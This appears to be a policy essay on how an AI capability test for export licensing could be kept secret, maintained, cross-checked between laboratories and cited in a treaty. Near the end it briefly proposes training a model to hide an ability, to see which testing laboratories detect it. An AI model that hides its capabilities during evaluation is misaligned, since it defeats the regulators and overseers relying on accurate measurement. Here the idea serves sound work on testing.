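A public test lets exporters classify their own models, as they do with lathes, and a court can check the result by repeating the test. But once the test is published, its questions can enter training data and contaminate later results. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes several levels of access between a fully public test and a closed one. The table compares the main options for a licensing test.

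| Option | Can exporters classify their own models? | Can a court check the result? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Yes | Yes | Tasks enter training data |
| Public tasks, private answers | No, they must submit answers | Yes, with access to the key | Developers can work out the answers |
| Public method and practice tasks, private final tasks | Roughly | Yes, in a closed hearing | The two sets must stay equally hard |
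| New tasks for each round, published afterwards | Roughly | Yes, after the round | Cost of writing and matching new tasks |
| Private test by an accredited laboratory | No, they need a ruling | Mostly the procedure | Delay, and trust in the laboratory |

A public method with private final tasks looks most promising. *GIM* (2026) provides some evidence that exporters could use public practice tasks to predict their results on the private ones. It has a public half and a private half, and across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97 and typically differed by much less than the margin of error. If developers later trained on the public half, a gap would open between the two estimates, which would warn the tester of contamination.

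The practice score could be enough for models far from the limit. Only developers whose score fell within a set distance of the limit would need the private test, so there would be fewer official tests and the private tasks would be exposed less often.

Each time a tester sends a private task to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record it. The laboratory can prevent this by running the weights on its own machines. Developers usually guard their weights closely, but one that has asked to send them to a foreign customer has little reason to object to sharing them with a laboratory under strict security.

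Secret test tasks could cause a harder problem in court. By the reasoning of the EU court's cigarette ruling, an unpublished standard binds only companies that can obtain it. Exporters can't obtain secret tasks, so a legal duty based directly on a score from them might not stand. It would probably be safer for the government to publish the method, then issue an official ruling on a named model that the developer could appeal. On appeal, an expert bound to secrecy could examine the tasks and transcripts. The government could publish the tasks once it stopped using them.

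The tasks also have to be kept secret from the developers whose models are tested. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath kept its questions hidden. But according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose that OpenAI had funded it until after OpenAI had announced its own model's score.

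## Who could maintain the test?

A legal test of AI capability would need a maintainer to do several jobs, including keeping the private tasks away from developers. Maintaining the test for machine tools takes little work. An ISO committee has revised ISO 230-2 about once every nine years, and nobody has to guard test material because each tester picks fresh target positions.

### What the job includes

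| Job | For machine tools | For AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the tasks | Not needed | Guard secret tasks and answer keys, write new ones |
| Issue editions | ISO, every nine years or so | New tasks every few months, a new method less often |
| Certify equivalents | Nobody; exporters judge for themselves | Run both tests on the same models and compare |
| Compare laboratories | Mostly by calibrating their instruments | Send several laboratories the same model |
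| Answer disputes | Licensing authorities and courts | The same, helped by experts who may see the tasks |
| Keep pace with models | Not needed | Add new scaffolds, review token budgets, retire leaked tasks |

Setting the limit isn't part of the maintainer's job. For lathes, an ISO committee writes the test and governments choose the limit of 0.9 micrometres, so engineers don't decide who needs a licence. That division is harder to keep for AI, because the maintainer would have to adjust the limit for every new set of tasks.

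A good maintainer would work fast, know how to test models, keep secrets and be independent of the companies whose models it tests. The United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models, would also both need to accept it. If only one country used the test, a buyer could often get from the other what the first refused to sell.

### A standards committee

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which dates from 2017. The American standards body, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and China's standards body votes on its drafts. Of the candidates that already work on AI, it is the only one in which both countries take a full part. A standard goes through these steps:

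1. A national standards body proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and, in a committee of this size, at least five offer experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft, and the subcommittee comments until it reaches consensus.
3. National members get twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
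4. If the draft then needs technical changes, members get another eight weeks to vote on the final text.

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If Anthropic kept up its pace from the second half of 2026, it would release about fourteen new versions of its leading model in that time.

Three years may be optimistic for a contested subject. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act by 30 April 2025, on matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed drafts could skip the final vote, and aimed to finish by late 2026. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties that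 rely on the standards. For many systems, the start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

A test of one ability would be shorter than this set, which covers how companies manage risk in products from hiring software to medical devices. But the committee expected to finish about a year and a half late, even though it had a firm request, a deadline and an industry waiting for the result.

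SC 42 also can't keep test tasks secret, because ISO sells its documents to anyone and developers' own staff can sit on its working groups. It could still write the test method. China's draft export rules would make that easier, because the Ministry of Commerce plans automatic licences for technology that companies export while helping to set international standards.

### Governments' own bodies

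The regimes already have experts who draft control-list entries. Wassenaar's experts meet in Vienna and keep their discussions confidential. They know how an entry can go wrong, but they have no laboratory. An entry for AI models would most naturally go on Wassenaar's list. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar, and Russia, a Wassenaar member, can block any change.

National institutes have the laboratories to maintain a test. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it didn't disclose the document,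 the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Another government can't accept a test as equivalent to its own without knowing what the test measures.

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has the longest record of testing leading models, but it cannot require developers to submit them. In September there were reports that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

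China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings together universities and research institutes and represents them abroad. Several state bodies and industry associations write test standards.

CAISI, the UK institute and the AI Office belong to NAAIMES, the international network of institutes founded in November 2024. According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the British government department DSIT, the network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. It has no laboratory or legal powers of its own, and China isn't a member. Its first guidance document came out twenty months after it was founded.

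China promotes a different forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It sits outside the UN system, and Caixin Global (2026) connects it with Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States is not among them. WAICO has no record of testing models yet, but China's commerce ministry has tied a promise of easier technology exports among members to joint rule-writing, so a Chinese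 test could spread that way.

### Private groups

METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and NAAIMES refers testers of agents to METR's example protocol. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath and other benchmarks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes speed tests for AI chips and a safety test for chatbots. In the chip tests, companies submit their own results and competitors check them. This could also work for an export test, because a company would gain if its rival's model needed a licence and its own did not.

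These groups can produce a new test in months, but their funding raises doubts. Some members of MLCommons make the chips it rates, and Epoch AI was slow to disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Huo (2026) wrote in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in September, while doubts continued about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

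| Candidate | Speed | Skill in testing models | Independence from developers | Secrecy | Accepted by the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Years | Writes methods, runs no tests | Developers' staff take part | None | Both |
| Regime experts | Yearly lists | Little | Good | Good | Both in the NSG, only the US in Wassenaar |
| National institutes | Months | High in several | Good, but most need developers' consent | Good | Each by its own government |
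| NAAIMES | Over a year per document | High | As for its members | Untested | US only |
| WAICO | Unknown | Unproven | Unknown | Unknown | China only |
| METR, Epoch AI, MLCommons | Months | High | Depends on funding | Good | Neither, formally |

### How far do laboratories agree?

The members of NAAIMES have run joint tests since 2024, and these are the best evidence on whether different laboratories would get the same score. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results, in per cent:

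| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Their mathematics scores still differed because their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. The institutes found this only after they had exchanged code and read one another's transcripts. If a law had set a limit of 90 per cent, the model would have needed a licence under the other two institutes' results but not under Singapore's.

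For the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American one spent extra time on detailed instructions and got the highest score. The standard deviation between the three results is 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the British and American institutes reported for their own scores (0.4 and 0.3 points). A confidence interval from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what another would find.

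*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Delaborde and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) reports about 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents.

The third exercise tested agents throughout. To test for fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the institutes divided the marking by language. Two AI judges marked the same transcripts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. A common disagreement was over agents that began a fraudulent task and then stopped to ask a question. People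 tended to mark this as a failure, while some judges marked it as a pass.

To test hacking ability, the UK, Australia and the AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each. They started from a common set-up, based on CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark, and changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit to 5 million barely raised scores. Making the answers more random lowered one model's score but not the other's. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models.) The test computers also had faults, such as missing files, which turned up in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Faults like these lower a score, so an exporter has no reason to report them.

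In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes tried something closer to what a law would need. They agreed on 12 office tasks for agents, such as handling a refund without revealing private data, and on the marking criteria and the judge. Each then built its own test system and ran three models ten times on every task. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, count the runs that were fully correct and fully safe:

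| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other. In the sixth, model B's scores differ by 23 points, which would rarely happen by chance with 60 runs on each side. If the limit were 50 per cent, model B would need a licence in Singapore but not in Korea. Its runs were almost always safe in both systems, so the gap came from how often it finished the task correctly. Baek and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the systems differed in several ways. For example, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated customer a question in Korea, while in Singapore it could ask directly.

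Their marking went much better than in the third exercise. They had split each task into 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions, worded as facts where possible ("No API keys were disclosed in any email"). In a sample checked by people, the judge agreed with the human checkers on 99.3 per cent of the questions in Singapore and 95.6 per cent in Korea. Agreement on whole runs in Singapore was 91.7 per cent, still above the 59 to 85 per cent of the third exercise. A maintainer could therefore fix most of the problems with judges by writing narrower questions. Differences between test systems look harder to remove unless every laboratory runs the same software.

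### How the OPCW checks its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has had to solve a similar problem between states that distrust each other. When its inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must examine them. To gain and keep approval, a laboratory must repeatedly pass proficiency tests in which only the organisers know the answers.

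The OPCW normally holds two such tests a year. One outside laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the reports. Participants get six samples and 15 days, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, which contained seven chemicals to find, and a Spanish one reviewed the results. OPCW (2026) gives the grades of the 25 regular participants:

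| Grade | Meaning | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Six of seven | 8 |
| C | More found than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data didn't sufficiently support any of the identifications. Participants had two weeks to contest their marks. Any laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

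To be on the OPCW's approved list, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, as well as accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory that no longer meets these requirements can be suspended or removed from the list, and the OPCW then stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. The United States, China and Russia have two each, and Iran has one.

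After trial rounds, the OPCW also extended the scheme to biotoxins, and 28 laboratories took part in the latest test.

An AI version would face a difficulty that chemists don't, because nobody knows a model's true score. Where there is no known answer, organisers of proficiency tests often compare each laboratory with the group:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the group's average and σ is the spread the organisers consider acceptable. By convention, a z beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and beyond 3 is a failure. In the 2024 reading test the average was 77.8. With a σ of 2 points, Singapore would get a z of −0.2, the UK −2.3 and the US 2.4.

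The American institute would get a warning, although it probably came closest to what the model could do, because it had put the most work into the prompt. For a capability test, a better reference is the highest score that other laboratories can reproduce. Measured against 82.7, Singapore gets −2.6 and the UK −4.7, a clear failure. (The institutes varied their prompts deliberately, so the figures only illustrate the method.)

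The organisers could also copy the chemists more directly by training a model to hide an ability, giving the model to every laboratory, and seeing which ones find the ability. That would test the skill that matters most when an exporter wants a low score.

### Four ways to divide the work

Given the candidates' strengths, SC 42 seems suited to maintaining the method and national institutes to running the tests. The standard would cover what rarely changes, such as how to draw tasks, how many runs to do and how to calculate the interval. The institutes would keep the tasks, token budgets and approved scaffolds in a register that they update every few months. But adding one scaffold can move a score by ten points, so whoever kept the register would have the most control over results. The obvious keeper is NAAIMES, but China has no seat there.

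A single international organisation with its own laboratory would give every member a say. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. But such an organisation could take many years to set up. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention before states signed it in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. The laboratory would also have to hold the weights of many of the world's most capable models, and few governments or companies would trust it to keep those weights from being stolen.

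Each exporting state could instead test its own companies' models, with OPCW-style checks on the laboratories. Nobody would need to share secret weights, because the laboratories could compare results on open models, as the institutes did with Llama. This looks like the only arrangement that the United States and China might both accept in the next few years. However, a laboratory could pass every comparison and still test its own country's models leniently. The OPCW reduces that risk by sending each real sample to at least two laboratories. Doing the same with an AI model would mean sending its weights to a second country's laboratory, which is the kind of export the licence is meant to control.

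The last option is to accredit private laboratories, as the US rule of January 2026 does for chips bound for China. Governments could add capacity quickly this way. But if exporters choose and pay the laboratories, those known for low scores will attract customers. A licensing authority could remove most of the incentive to give low scores by assigning laboratories at random and collecting the fees itself.

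### How would a treaty cite the test?

A treaty or control list could cite a dated edition of the method, for the reasons that favour dated references to ISO 230-2. The reference to the tasks would have to be undated, because a fixed set would leak or become too easy before the states agreed on an amendment. An entry might therefore cover models that solve at least 60 per cent of "the current task set" when tested by the 2028 edition of the method. The maintainer could then change the tasks without an amendment, so the treaty has to limit those changes.

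The main safeguard is to compare each new set of tasks with the old one on models known not to have trained on either, and adjust the limit to match. Small errors still build up. If each change of tasks introduces an independent error of typically 1 point, and the maintainer changes the set four times a year, the limit will typically have drifted by √12, or about 3.5 points, after three years. States would need to review the limit at least every three years.

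States could also keep a right to object. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change recommended by the OPCW's Executive Council counts as approved unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. A new task set would lose much of its useful life in 90 days, so 30 might be more sensible. The states would judge the results of the comparison, since most of them shouldn't see the tasks.

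The same comparison could determine what counts as a national equivalent, a term Annex I doesn't define for machine tools. If a Chinese institute had its own test, for example, the two maintainers would run the two tests on the same 20 open models. The Chinese test would qualify if both tests agreed on whether each model was over the limit, leaving out models within five points of it. Each country could then keep its own tasks secret from the other.

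The treaty also has to keep working if the maintainer changes. The American and British institutes were both renamed in 2025 and given a stronger focus on national security, and the network was renamed that December. A treaty that had named any of them in 2024 would already be out of date, though adding "or its successor" would cover a new name. The treaty needs a default in case the maintainer loses its funding or a major state withdraws. For example, the last task set could stay in force for a year, after which every model above a training-compute limit would require a licence.
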